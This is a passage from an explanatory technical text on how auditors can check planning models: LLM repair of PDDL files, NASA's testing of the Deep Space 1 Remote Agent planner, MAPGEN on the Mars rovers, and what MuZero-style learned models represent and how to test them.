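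Each repair received two scores. The F1 score measures how well the proposed edits match those that would restore the original file. It combines the share of proposed edits that are right with the share of needed edits that the model found. The test pass rate is the share of test plans that behave as they should after the repair.

| Method | Mean F1 | Mean test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 0.49 | 1 (by design) |
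| GLM 5.2, damaged file only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, file and test plans | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The two language-model rows show the best result for each kind of prompt, and both used extra reasoning effort. In the Thoughtful domain, both repairs passed only 6 per cent of the tests.

A repair can have a high F1 score and still leave the file broken, because one wrong line affects every plan that uses it. If a file needs ten edits and a model finds nine, with no wrong ones, its F1 score is about 0.95. But if the tenth edit belongs to an action that every plan needs, all the plans that should work may still fail. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that a reliable stand-alone repair tool needs a near-perfect pass rate as well as a high F1 score.

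The symbolic program has the opposite weakness. It passes every test, but many of its edits differ from the original ones, and a finite set of tests may not reveal the difference. The researchers suggest using a language model to rank plausible repairs and a symbolic program to guarantee that they pass the tests, though they have not yet built this combination. They also caution that the models may have been trained on these public domains. They left out one domain whose names are deliberately misleading, so the scores apply to files whose names describe their meaning. A language model relies on names like `carrying` and would lose that clue if the name were `p17`.

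### Why the cold-storage rule stays hidden

None of these checks finds the missing cold-storage rule. The parser and TIM examine only what is in the file, and nothing there is inconsistent. VAL confirms that the sample reaches the laboratory. A model checker cannot search for a warm sample, because the file has no fact for warmth. Even the experts may miss the rule, because the engineer's summary has no sentence about temperature for them to correct. They are more likely to think of it if the engineer also asks an open question, such as what could make a delivered sample useless.

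If nobody asks, the hospital may find out when the laboratory rejects a warm sample. The engineer could then add that delivery to the list of plans that should fail. But it has the same three actions and the same starting facts as the deliveries that went well. No change to the preconditions and effects can make one plan both work and fail, so the repair program will report that no solution exists. The engineer could infer from this that the file lacks a fact that distinguishes the bad delivery from the good ones, but they would have to ask the laboratory to learn that the fact is temperature.

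## How NASA tested the planners of Deep Space 1 and the Mars rovers

In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in two sessions during one week. Operators usually send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. The Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine for up to twelve hours, and planned the activities on board. Nobody would review those plans before the probe carried them out, so engineers on the ground had to look for the planner's mistakes beforehand.

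The planner was one part of the Remote Agent. Another part, the executive, carried out the plan by sending commands to the probe's flight software. A diagnosis program inferred from sensor readings which devices had failed. If the executive could not complete a plan, it put the probe into a safe idle state and requested a new plan.

### The spacecraft's written model

The planner used a domain model written in a language other than PDDL. NASA's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), describes this language as organised around timelines. Each timeline follows one aspect of the spacecraft, such as where it is pointing or what its camera is doing. Tokens fill the timeline, each representing an activity or state that lasts for a period, such as "turning from Earth to the asteroid" or "camera off". The planner started with tokens for the goals and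 the initial state, then added more until the plan satisfied every constraint in the model.

For example, the model had three constraints on firing the ion engine. The engine had to be on standby immediately before and after, the probe had to point in the required direction throughout, and the firing needed 2,416 watts. An engineer could read these constraints much like preconditions, but they also covered time and power, which the hospital robot's file leaves out.

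However, some of the planner's assumptions were in other software. How long a turn took depended on the probe's position and orientation, so the planner got each duration from the attitude control system. The navigation system supplied the list of asteroids to photograph and the thrust required. An auditor who read only the model would learn that turns take time, but not how long they take.

### A second set of requirements

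Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, distinguish two ways the planner could fail. It could find no plan within its time limit, which they call a failure to converge, or it could return an incorrect plan. Ideally, they would have proved that every plan the model allowed met the requirements. They thought this might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning no procedure could settle every case. So they tested individual plans instead.

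The team checked plans against a small set of requirements written separately from the domain model, because a plan made from a false model will agree with that model, as VAL's acceptance of the faulty lift plan showed. They wrote the requirements in first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements such as "for every thrusting period there is a matching pointing period". Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of the requirements. A program then loaded each plan into a database and checked whether it met them.

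The same program checked whether the planner had followed its own model. It automatically translated each constraint into a statement of the form

*A* → *B* ∧ *R*(*A*, *B*).

This means that if the plan contains token *A*, it must also contain token *B*, with the time relation *R* between them. For the engine, *A* could be a period of thrust, *B* a period of pointing in the right direction, and *R* the condition that *B* covers all of *A*. A plan that broke one of these statements was evidence of a bug in the planner's search. If a plan obeyed them all but broke a reviewed requirement, the error was more likely to be in the model.

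The method depended on the engineers' review, and the engineers could overlook a missing requirement or approve an English sentence that did not match the logic behind it. Smith and colleagues say that methods to deal with both risks are still needed.

### Choosing the test cases

The team described the planner's input with twenty parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera, the number of asteroids to photograph and the length of turns. Some parameters had unlimited possible values, so a test engineer picked a few for each. This still gave more than a billion combinations before the team excluded impossible ones.

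All-pairs testing needs fewer cases because it only requires each value of a parameter to appear at least once with each value of every other parameter. Suppose the hospital robot can start on any of three floors, make one to four deliveries, and find the lift either busy or free. There are 24 combinations, but 12 well-chosen cases cover every pair. A bug that depends on only one or two of these values will show up in at least one case.

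For *k* parameters with *v* values each, Smith and colleagues give the number of all-pairs cases as proportional to

(*v*/2) log₂ *k*.

The method is practical because the number of cases grows logarithmically with the number of parameters, so going from 20 to 40 parameters adds no more cases than going from 10 to 20. Extra values add more cases than the formula suggests. Two parameters with *v* values each have *v*² pairs, and each case can cover only one of them, so testing every pair takes at least *v*² cases.

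All-pairs cases are also hard to diagnose, since each differs from normal operation in several ways at once. The team therefore added an "all-values" set. It began with a baseline case that was known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time, so a failure had an obvious cause. If parameter *i* has *v*ᵢ values and there are *n* parameters, this takes

1 + Σ(*v*ᵢ − 1) cases, summed over *i* = 1 to *n*.

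The hospital example needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 cases. When an all-pairs case failed, the testers first assumed the failure had the same cause as that of any failed all-values case that shared a value with it. They investigated further only if the all-pairs case still failed after that cause was fixed.

Smith and colleagues say they ran 289 cases, but they list only 267, made up of 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces with other software. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface tests twice. Bernard and colleagues give a total of about 269, which also suggests that the lower number is closer to the true one.

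### What the tests cost and found

One round of testing took about six work-weeks, and the team repeated the tests for each new software release, every six to eight weeks. Running the cases took only about half a working day. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took three weeks, reviewing the results took a week and a half, and filing and closing bug reports took a week.

Much of the updating was needed because the model had changed. If an engineer redefined a token, the input files that used it had to change too. A mistake in those files could make a sound planner fail a test or a faulty one pass. Failures to converge were especially slow to diagnose because the tester had no plan to examine and had to look through a record of the search for signs of excessive backtracking.

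Smith and colleagues recorded 193 bugs, of which the two systematic test sets found 129:

| Type of bug | All-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Other tests and chance discoveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

The systematic tests caught 88 per cent of the known convergence and correctness bugs, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the planning engine. Tests that covered pairs of values caught fairly few bugs that tests covering single values missed, except for convergence bugs. Smith and colleagues suggest that convergence bugs often come from several constraints interacting, so changing one value is less likely to trigger them.

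These percentages cover only the bugs that someone found, so they can't show how many remained. Smith and colleagues suggest planting known faults in a system and counting how many the tests detect.

It is also unclear how often the written model was at fault. Bernard and colleagues attribute about 45 per cent of the planner's 233 problem reports to the model and fewer than 10 per cent to the engine, but engine bugs make up 30 per cent in the table above. The two sources count different things, since the problem reports included requests for changes as well as bugs. The sources probably also define "engine" differently.

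### Gaps in the test suite

The team had no coverage metric, a measure of how much of a system its tests exercise. Programmers can record which lines of code a test suite runs, but Smith and colleagues knew of no equivalent for a planning model in 2000. The team therefore probably ran more cases than it needed, and still could not say what it had missed. One of their proposals was to record which constraints each test plan used, so testers could find the constraints that no plan had exercised.

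The test engineer chose values largely by intuition, and some choices were wrong. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the longest turn in the tests lasted 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. One bug depended on the combination of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photography session, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing could not reliably find it, and the team discovered it by chance. An equation relating the three quantities would have identified the dangerous values, but the test generator did not use the model's structure.

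The mission also changed after the team had built its tests around a twelve-hour scenario and a six-day scenario. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project decided that the Remote Agent should not switch off the camera, because of concerns about temperature. It also limited thrust to about twelve hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one, which left no spare time between activities. The planner now had to undo and retry more of its choices, and it sometimes ran out of time.

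Smith and colleagues write that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but they contradict this later in the same paper, where they say the change caused new failures to converge. Nayak and colleagues support the later statement. They report 22 change requests for the planner in 1999, most of them for searches that ran out of time, and list the new scenario among the causes.

It was too late to rebuild the test suite, so the team concentrated on the moments when a fault might force the planner to start again. The two-day scenario had 172,800 such moments, one for each second. Engineers used their knowledge of the model to find 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs. The engineers estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of starting times, and prepared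 procedures in case it did.

Smith and colleagues later calculated that broader testing would have been feasible. Describing almost any set of goals would take about 140 parameters, and all-pairs testing with three values per parameter would need 175 cases. The testers would also have to exclude impossible sets of goals automatically. Finding every impossible set is at least as hard as planning, but simpler checks could catch many.

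The team did not fix every bug it found. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve each software change, because any change meant more testing. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Bernard and colleagues explain that the team sometimes left an error in the model and adopted an operating rule to avoid the situation that would trigger it. An auditor would need to know about such rules as well as the model, because a later mission might reuse the model without them.

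Bernard and colleagues also found that parts of the model could rest on "different, implicit, conflicting assumptions", which made the effects of even small changes hard to predict. People could read each constraint in the modeling language, but they couldn't see every interaction by reading the constraints one at a time.

### The deadlock in flight

The first session began on 17 May, and the planner's search soon took a different path from the one the team had seen on the ground. The planner produced a correct plan, but the difference worried the team. They later found that the file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

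The next morning, the Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine when the plan required it. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the probe itself was healthy. Two tasks in the executive's code were each waiting for the other, a fault that programmers call a deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct how it happened:

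1. The first task checks a counter and finds that no new signal has arrived.
2. Before it goes to sleep, the second task sends a signal.
3. The first task has already made its check, so it goes to sleep and misses the signal.
4. The second task waits for a reply that only the first can send.

The usual remedy is a critical section, which prevents other tasks from interrupting between the check and the sleep. The executive's code lacked one at this point. The fault required such precise timing that it never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground.

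No inspection of the domain model would have found this error, because the plan correctly specified when to stop the engine and the executive failed to carry it out. The argument that covers every plan depends on the machine executing plans as written, an assumption that had received less attention than the model. Bernard and colleagues say they focused their formal testing on the models and tested the underlying software mainly as a side effect.

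Havelund and colleagues had found the same type of error two years earlier, in another part of the executive. In 1997, before the code that failed in flight was written, they used a model checker called SPIN to explore the different orders in which the executive's tasks could run. They found five errors, one of which had the same missed-signal pattern. Building a simplified model of the code took about twelve person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. They did not extend the work to the rest of the executive because they were evaluating the technique, not certifying the spacecraft.

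After the failure, the group tried to find the cause without help from the team that had already diagnosed it. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled some of these, and over one weekend their model checker found the deadlock. However, they had recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive. The exercise shows that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly, but the 1997 work is better evidence that it can find such an error before anyone suspects it.

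The Remote Agent team wrote a repair, but the project decided not to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough. Instead, on 21 May, the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the original code. This time a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so its record of that state was wrong, but this caused no harm. The designers had known that a lost message could cause such an error, but had considered regular updates outside the scope of the experiment.

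The two sessions met all of the experiment's objectives, which were to demonstrate abilities such as planning on board and replanning after a simulated fault. The sessions were too short to show how often the planner would fail. Smith and colleagues report that the planner had no faults in flight, but that they had no objective measure of its reliability.

### Planning with people on the Mars rovers

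On NASA's next large planning project, people could inspect every plan before it ran. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and staff on Earth prepared a new plan for each rover every Martian day. They used MAPGEN, a program that Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. "Mixed-initiative" means a person and a program build the plan together.

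Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its time or power would be wasted. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to fit as many observations as possible into the day while obeying the flight rules for operating the rover safely. That person then had to explain the plan to scientists and engineers at an approval meeting.

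MAPGEN worked with three kinds of timing constraint:

| Kind | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model constraint | Flight rules and the definitions of activities | The arm must not move while the rover is driving |
| Daily constraint | The scientists' intentions for particular observations | Measurements of the atmosphere must be at least 30 minutes apart |
| Expedient constraint | An arbitrary choice that satisfies another rule | The arm moves first, and the rover drives afterwards |

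The third kind needed its own label because a rule against doing two things at once leaves their order open. The planner has to choose an order, but a person may have a good reason to prefer the other one. Unlike the dungeon file from the modelling contest, MAPGEN kept these arbitrary choices separate from the flight rules, so staff could change the choices without breaking a rule.

Staff could see the activities on a timeline and drag them to new positions. In an ordinary move, MAPGEN kept the activity within the range that all current constraints allowed, and shifted other activities if necessary. In a "super-move", it temporarily dropped the expedient constraints so the user could reverse the order of two activities. Staff could also remove activities from the plan, and use a separate editor to add, change or delete daily constraints.

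MAPGEN split the knowledge behind a plan between two systems: a planner that reasoned about constraints and APGEN, an older plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. APGEN simulated the plan to calculate its resource use. It could report a violation but could not work out how to fix it. Each system had its own database, and another component kept the two databases consistent. An auditor would have had to examine both systems and the link between them.

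Bresina and colleagues also describe weaknesses in MAPGEN. Its constraint planner could not work out the consequences of a plan that already broke a constraint, so after a user edited the plan, MAPGEN first had to adjust it. To respond quickly, MAPGEN did not search every possibility. It left out an observation if finding a place for it took too long, given its priority, so a missing observation did not prove that there was no room for it.

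The most automatic function, "plan all", produced a complete plan with nearly as many observations as possible, but staff rarely used it. They had to defend the plan at the approval meeting and found it hard to explain why it was structured as it was. They preferred to add a few observations at a time and check the result as they went. Staff could read the written rules throughout, but this did not make a finished plan easy to understand.

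The automatic plans also did not account for preferences that nobody had put into the model. Scientists had views about which observations they would least mind losing, and engineers cared about how a plan used power over the day and how hard it would be to turn into commands. Bresina and colleagues considered it infeasible to write all of this down. Staff could apply what they knew by editing the day's plan, but editing it did not add their reasons to the model, so they might have to make the same correction the next day.

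## What a MuZero-style model is trained to represent

Unlike MAPGEN, whose users could look up the flight rules even when they could not explain a finished plan, MuZero has no rules to look up. DeepMind built it to learn games from play alone. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, and outscored the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

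AlphaZero used a simulator of the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a trained network for all three. An auditor can start from the training objective, which is public and determines what the network had to get right and what it could leave out.

### Representation, dynamics and prediction

The model consists of three functions that pass between them a hidden state, which is an unlabelled list of numbers. The variable *k* is the number of imagined steps into the future.

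| Function | Formula | Its job in a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) | Turn the sensor readings so far into a hidden state |
| Dynamics | *r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ) | Predict the reward and the next hidden state if the robot takes action *a*, such as riding the lift |
| Prediction | *p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ) | Estimate how promising each action is (*p*) and how much reward will follow (*v*) |

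A reward is a number, such as points in a game, that the agent receives from its environment and tries to maximise. The representation function runs once per decision. Every later state in the search comes from the dynamics function, without new sensor readings.

### How the search uses the model

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each round, called a simulation, has three stages:

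1. **Selection.** Starting from the present, the program follows the highest-scoring action at each state until it reaches one it has not yet tried.
2. **Expansion.** The dynamics function predicts the reward and next hidden state for that action, and the prediction function evaluates the new state.
3. **Backup.** The program combines the predicted rewards with that evaluation and updates the average value of every action on the path.

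The score in the first stage is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is the action's average value so far, *P* is its probability according to the prediction function, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor *c* starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. Suppose the search has tried "take the lift" 12 times, with an average value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, and "wait" 4 times, with an average value of 0.4 and a probability of 0.4. The scores are about 0.73 and 0.80, so the next simulation tries waiting, even though its average value is lower. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

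The program checks which actions are legal only at the first step, where it can query the real environment. Deeper in the search tree, it has no equivalent of a precondition. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the network quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in its training data. But the dynamics function will still return a next state for any action. If an auditor tests it with a robot delivering a sample it isn't carrying, the function will return a prediction that training never corrected against a recorded delivery.

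It is also harder than it was for the PDDL file to tell whether the agent's choices depend on a given prediction, because *P* guides the search independently of the predicted outcomes. In Atari, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to taking the action the prediction function rates highest. So an auditor who finds a false prediction in the dynamics function cannot assume that it changes what the agent does.

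### The training loss

Training compares imagined steps with recorded ones. The program takes a stretch of past play, encodes the observations up to its start, and runs the dynamics function through the actions that the agent actually took, for *K* = 5 steps. It then adjusts all the weights, *θ*, to reduce

*l*ₜ(*θ*) = Σₖ [ *l*ʳ(*u*ₜ₊ₖ, *r*ₜᵏ) + *l*ᵛ(*z*ₜ₊ₖ, *v*ₜᵏ) + *l*ᵖ(*π*ₜ₊ₖ, *p*ₜᵏ) ] + *c*‖*θ*‖², summed over *k* = 0 to *K*.

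The first term compares each predicted reward with the real reward *u*. The second compares the predicted value with *z*, which is the final result in a board game. In Atari, *z* is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows, with later rewards counting for less. The third term compares the predicted action probabilities with *π*, the proportions in which the search tried each action. As Oh points out, this means the search supplies improved targets for the model it searches. The last term, scaled by its own constant *c*, discourages large weights.

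No term in the loss compares the predicted hidden state with the real next state. After the robot has taken the lift, the representation function encodes its new sensor readings as a hidden state. The dynamics function may have predicted a completely different list of numbers before the ride, but the loss will be no higher as long as the rewards, values and action probabilities are correct. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, writing that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

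### Different dynamics, identical values

The value of a state under a policy *π* is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of *γ*:

*v*_π(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …].

Suppose the robot is on the ward with the sample on its tray, and its policy is to take the lift and then deliver. Delivery earns 1, nothing else earns anything, and *γ* is 0.9. In the real hospital the lift stalls on one ride in five, and the sample then arrives warm. Two models get this wrong in opposite ways:

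| What happens during the ride | Value if any delivery earns 1 | Value if only a cold delivery earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real hospital: 80% cold, 20% warm | 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Model A: always cold | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B: always warm | 0.9 | 0 |

Both models predict the right value if warm samples carry no penalty, even though they disagree about every sample. If the laboratory pays only for cold samples, both models' errors show up in the values they predict.

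Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this property a general definition. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes any function *v* that scores states and computes the expected reward of one step plus the discounted score of the state it leads to:

*T*_π[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + *γv*(*S′*)].

The policy *π* chooses the action *A*, and the transition function determines the next state *S′*. If *T̃*_π is the same operator computed with a model, the model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V*, when

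*T̃*_π *v* = *T*_π *v* for every *π* in Π and every *v* in *V*.

In the example, a function that scores only cold arrivals distinguishes the models, but one that scores warm and cold arrivals alike does not. Adding policies or functions never admits more models, and if the sets include every policy and function, only the true model remains. With only a few policies and functions, many models remain. The robot's transition function, with six states and three actions, has 90 probabilities to determine, and one policy with one function supplies six equations.

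Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, dropped the separate set of functions and required only that the policies' values agree:

*M*^∞(Π) = { *m̃* : *ṽ*_π = *v*_π for every *π* in Π }.

Many false models meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. One of them describes a grid of four rooms, and its rollouts include many diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow. The errors cancel out, so every policy still has its true value. The paper proves that the best policy in any such model is also the best in the real environment. The planner would therefore still choose well, even though an auditor watching the rollout would see many impossible moves.

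### Where the guarantee stops

That proof requires correct values for at least every deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in the same state. The guarantee for MuZero's loss is much weaker. With some simplifications and an assumption about how errors are distributed, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing this loss also reduces the value error for one policy, the one that produced the training data.

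The difference matters when a planner evaluates a new policy. Suppose any delivery earns 1, and the robot considers delivering cold samples while holding back warm ones. Model A, in which no sample ever warms, gave the exact value of the old policy, but it gives 0.9 for this one, whose true value on the ward is 0.72. Grimm and colleagues added a loss term for the values of past policies and obtained a small improvement in Atari. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that trained models were less accurate for policies further from the one that had collected the data.

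Random transitions cause another difficulty. MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, and its designers left random transitions to later work. *λ-models* (2023) and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) prove that if a model instead draws the next state at random, MuZero's value loss can favour wrong values even when the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. The model's draw is independent of what happened in the recording, so training may compare the value of an imagined cold arrival with the reward from a real warm one. This pulls the values of cold and warm arrivals towards each other.

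### Asking the model about temperature

*Proper Value Equivalence* also shows that if a state has two parts, *x* and *y*, and no policy in the set has a value that depends on *y*, a model can give *y* any dynamics and remain value equivalent. In the blood sample example, temperature is such a *y* if the hospital rewards warm and cold deliveries alike and the robot's policy ignores temperature. The model may then keep every sample cold, warm them all or omit temperature.

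The model may therefore contain no answer to the question of whether it assumes that samples stay cold. An auditor could at least establish that temperature was absent from the PDDL file by searching it. Under the MuZero loss, the network can leave temperature out but doesn't have to. It may retain some trace of temperature because warm samples coincide with stalled lifts, which delay the next delivery.

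Rewarding only cold deliveries would not necessarily make the model represent temperature either. If the robot has no thermometer and no way to foresee a stall, a model can predict a reward of 0.8 for every delivery, which gives the correct value of 0.72 on the ward. The network would then capture how often deliveries fail without representing why. It would need to represent something like temperature if the robot's sensors showed a sample warming while there was still time to fetch ice. To judge what training would push the network to represent, an auditor has to examine the reward and the sensors together.

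In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this precise for simple systems with quadratic costs, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. They prove that learning from costs alone, in the style of MuZero, yields a nearly optimal controller. One of their assumptions is that every direction in the state eventually affects the costs, which would not hold if the state included a temperature that never affects them.

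Even when the assumption holds, the method recovers the state only up to a rotation or reflection. If the cost is *x*² + *y*², the states (3, 4) and (5, 0) both cost 25, and the costs don't determine which axes the model uses. A single number in the hidden state could therefore mix temperature with position. Tian and colleagues also found that if the model is trained to predict only one step ahead, the encoded state and the predicted state can end up on different axes. Their algorithm realigns the two, while MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps of costs.

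### Training for reconstruction or consistency

Other learned models have to represent more than rewards and values. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dreamer agents as learning behaviour entirely in imagined rollouts. These agents belong to a family of models whose hidden states must contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. Tian and colleagues note that such models retain information whether or not it matters for the task, which makes them prone to distraction by irrelevant backgrounds.

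A third objective, consistency, requires the predicted hidden state to match the encoding of what the agent really observes next. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, combined both additions with the original loss, *L*_μ:

*L* = *L*_μ + *λ*_d Σₖ *l*ᵈ(*o*ₜ₊ₖ, *ô*ₜ₊ₖ) + *λ*_c Σₖ *l*ᶜ(*s*ₜ₊ₖ, *s*ₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵏ⁾).

The second part compares each real observation *o* with *ô*, the image that a decoder network produces from the predicted hidden state. The third compares the encoded state with the state predicted *k* steps earlier. The weights *λ*_d and *λ*_c set how much these two parts count, and setting both to zero gives ordinary MuZero.

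| Objective | What training compares | What an auditor gains | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, value and policy | Predicted and actual returns and choices | Predictions of reward to check against results | Anything that does not affect them |
| Reconstruction | Decoded and real observations | A picture of each predicted state | Anything the sensors do not record, and small details |
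| Consistency | Predicted and encoded hidden states | A direct check of each predicted state | Anything the encoding leaves out |

Guei and colleagues trained agents on five games and found that the decoder made little overall difference to how well the agents played. In Go, the decoded boards were accurate in positions like those from late in training. In Breakout, where the player has to keep hitting a ball with a paddle, the ball could be missing from the decoded image.

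The agent may still have had information about the ball, even though the decoded picture omits it. A ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's loss. A decoded picture is therefore better evidence of what a hidden state contains than of what it lacks. Adding a reconstruction loss during training also helps shape the hidden state, so a deployed agent trained without a decoder may represent its surroundings differently.

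The consistency term trains the predicted state to match the encoding of the real observation, which MuZero's loss doesn't do. But a match alone doesn't show what the numbers in the state represent. If the encoding of a real delivery omits temperature, a prediction that also omits it can match perfectly.

### Learned planners in 2026

MuZero's design is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a chapter to it and to descendants such as EfficientZero and Stochastic MuZero. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes COMET, a planner that also searches over hidden states but divides each one into slots meant to correspond to objects. An auditor could look for the slot that changes when the robot picks up a sample, which would leave much less of the state to examine. The slots would still have no labels, and the sample's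 slot might not include its temperature.

Developers now also build much larger world models by self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns to predict parts of its data without a reward, so what these models represent depends less on any one task's reward. Zidan and colleagues list Meta's V-JEPA 2, for planning by robots; DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments; and NVIDIA's Cosmos, for machines that act in the physical world. People can watch Genie's environments, as they can view a decoded image. V-JEPA 2 comes from a line of work that predicts representations instead of pictures, so auditing it raises the same difficulty as auditing a model trained with a consistency objective.

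### What the saving costs

The argument for training on value alone is that every network has limited capacity. A hospital camera records visitors, posters and changing light, and a network that has to reproduce all of them has less capacity left for the timing of the lift. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible. The tasks included crossing the four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had the least capacity. Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood can miss a model with exactly the right values, even when one is available, because it trades off accuracy across everything the model has to predict.

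The results in games support the same argument. In every game, MuZero outscored SimPLe, which predicted the screen itself and was the best earlier Atari agent that planned with a learned model. However, learning without predicting observations takes more data. Tian and colleagues point out that their method learns less from each step than methods that use the observations, because a cost is a single number while an observation contains many.

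Leaving out irrelevant detail is also safe only if the reward covers everything that matters. Suppose the laboratory begins to reject warm samples after the robot has trained for a year on a reward that ignored temperature. An engineer would have to add a fact for warmth to the PDDL file, along with the actions or events that cause it. A reconstruction model with a thermometer among its inputs might already predict temperature and need only a new reward. A MuZero-style model might have to learn about warming from new deliveries, some of which would fail.

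## Testing a learned dynamics model against the real environment

An auditor can work out from MuZero's loss what training pushed the network to predict, but has to run the network to find out how well it learned. The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of starting states and put the environment into each one.
2. Choose sequences of actions to try from each state.
3. Carry out the actions in the environment, and roll the model forward through the same actions without giving it new observations.
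4. Compare the predictions with what happened.

The choice of states and actions to test largely decides the result. If the auditor takes them from the hospital robot's ordinary deliveries, the test covers situations like those in the training data. But a planner also considers actions the robot has never taken, so the test has to include some of those. The auditor should report the errors by horizon (how many steps ahead the model predicts), by how likely the robot is to take the actions, and by checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at some point in training).

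The first step is hard outside a simulator. To compare riding the lift with waiting, the auditor would need to try each action with the ward, the lift and the sample in exactly the same starting state. Recordings of real deliveries avoid this difficulty, but they contain only the actions the robot took. Most researchers therefore run such tests on games or simulated robots, which a program can reset.

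### Value prediction error

He and colleagues trained and tested 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; 30 on a version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander with no randomness; and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved checkpoints during training.

MuZero's hidden states have no labelled counterpart in the environment, so the researchers compared rewards. If an agent takes *h* actions from time *t* and receives rewards *r*, the true value of that sequence is

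*v* = Σₖ *γ*ᵏ *r*ₜ₊ₖ, summed over *k* = 0 to *h* − 1.

The predicted value *v̂* is the same sum with the model's predicted rewards, and the value prediction error is |*v* − *v̂*|. Suppose the hospital robot rides the lift and then delivers a sample, earning rewards of 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.9, the true value is 0.9. If the model predicts rewards of 0.1 and 0.8, its value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the error is 0.08. This is smaller than the error in either reward because the first prediction was too high and the second too low, so the errors partly cancel.

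For a whole policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over the sequences the policy would produce, then take the absolute value. This leaves more room for errors to cancel. If the robot uses two lifts equally often, and the model overrates one by 0.5 and underrates the other by 0.5, the policy's error is zero. A planner comparing the two lifts would still be badly misled, so an auditor also needs the errors for individual sequences.

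The horizon results covered each agent's own behaviour, up to the number of steps used in training (ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. The errors became much larger when the researchers extended the horizon to 50 steps to compare checkpoints.

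To study unusual behaviour, they tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and throughout training.

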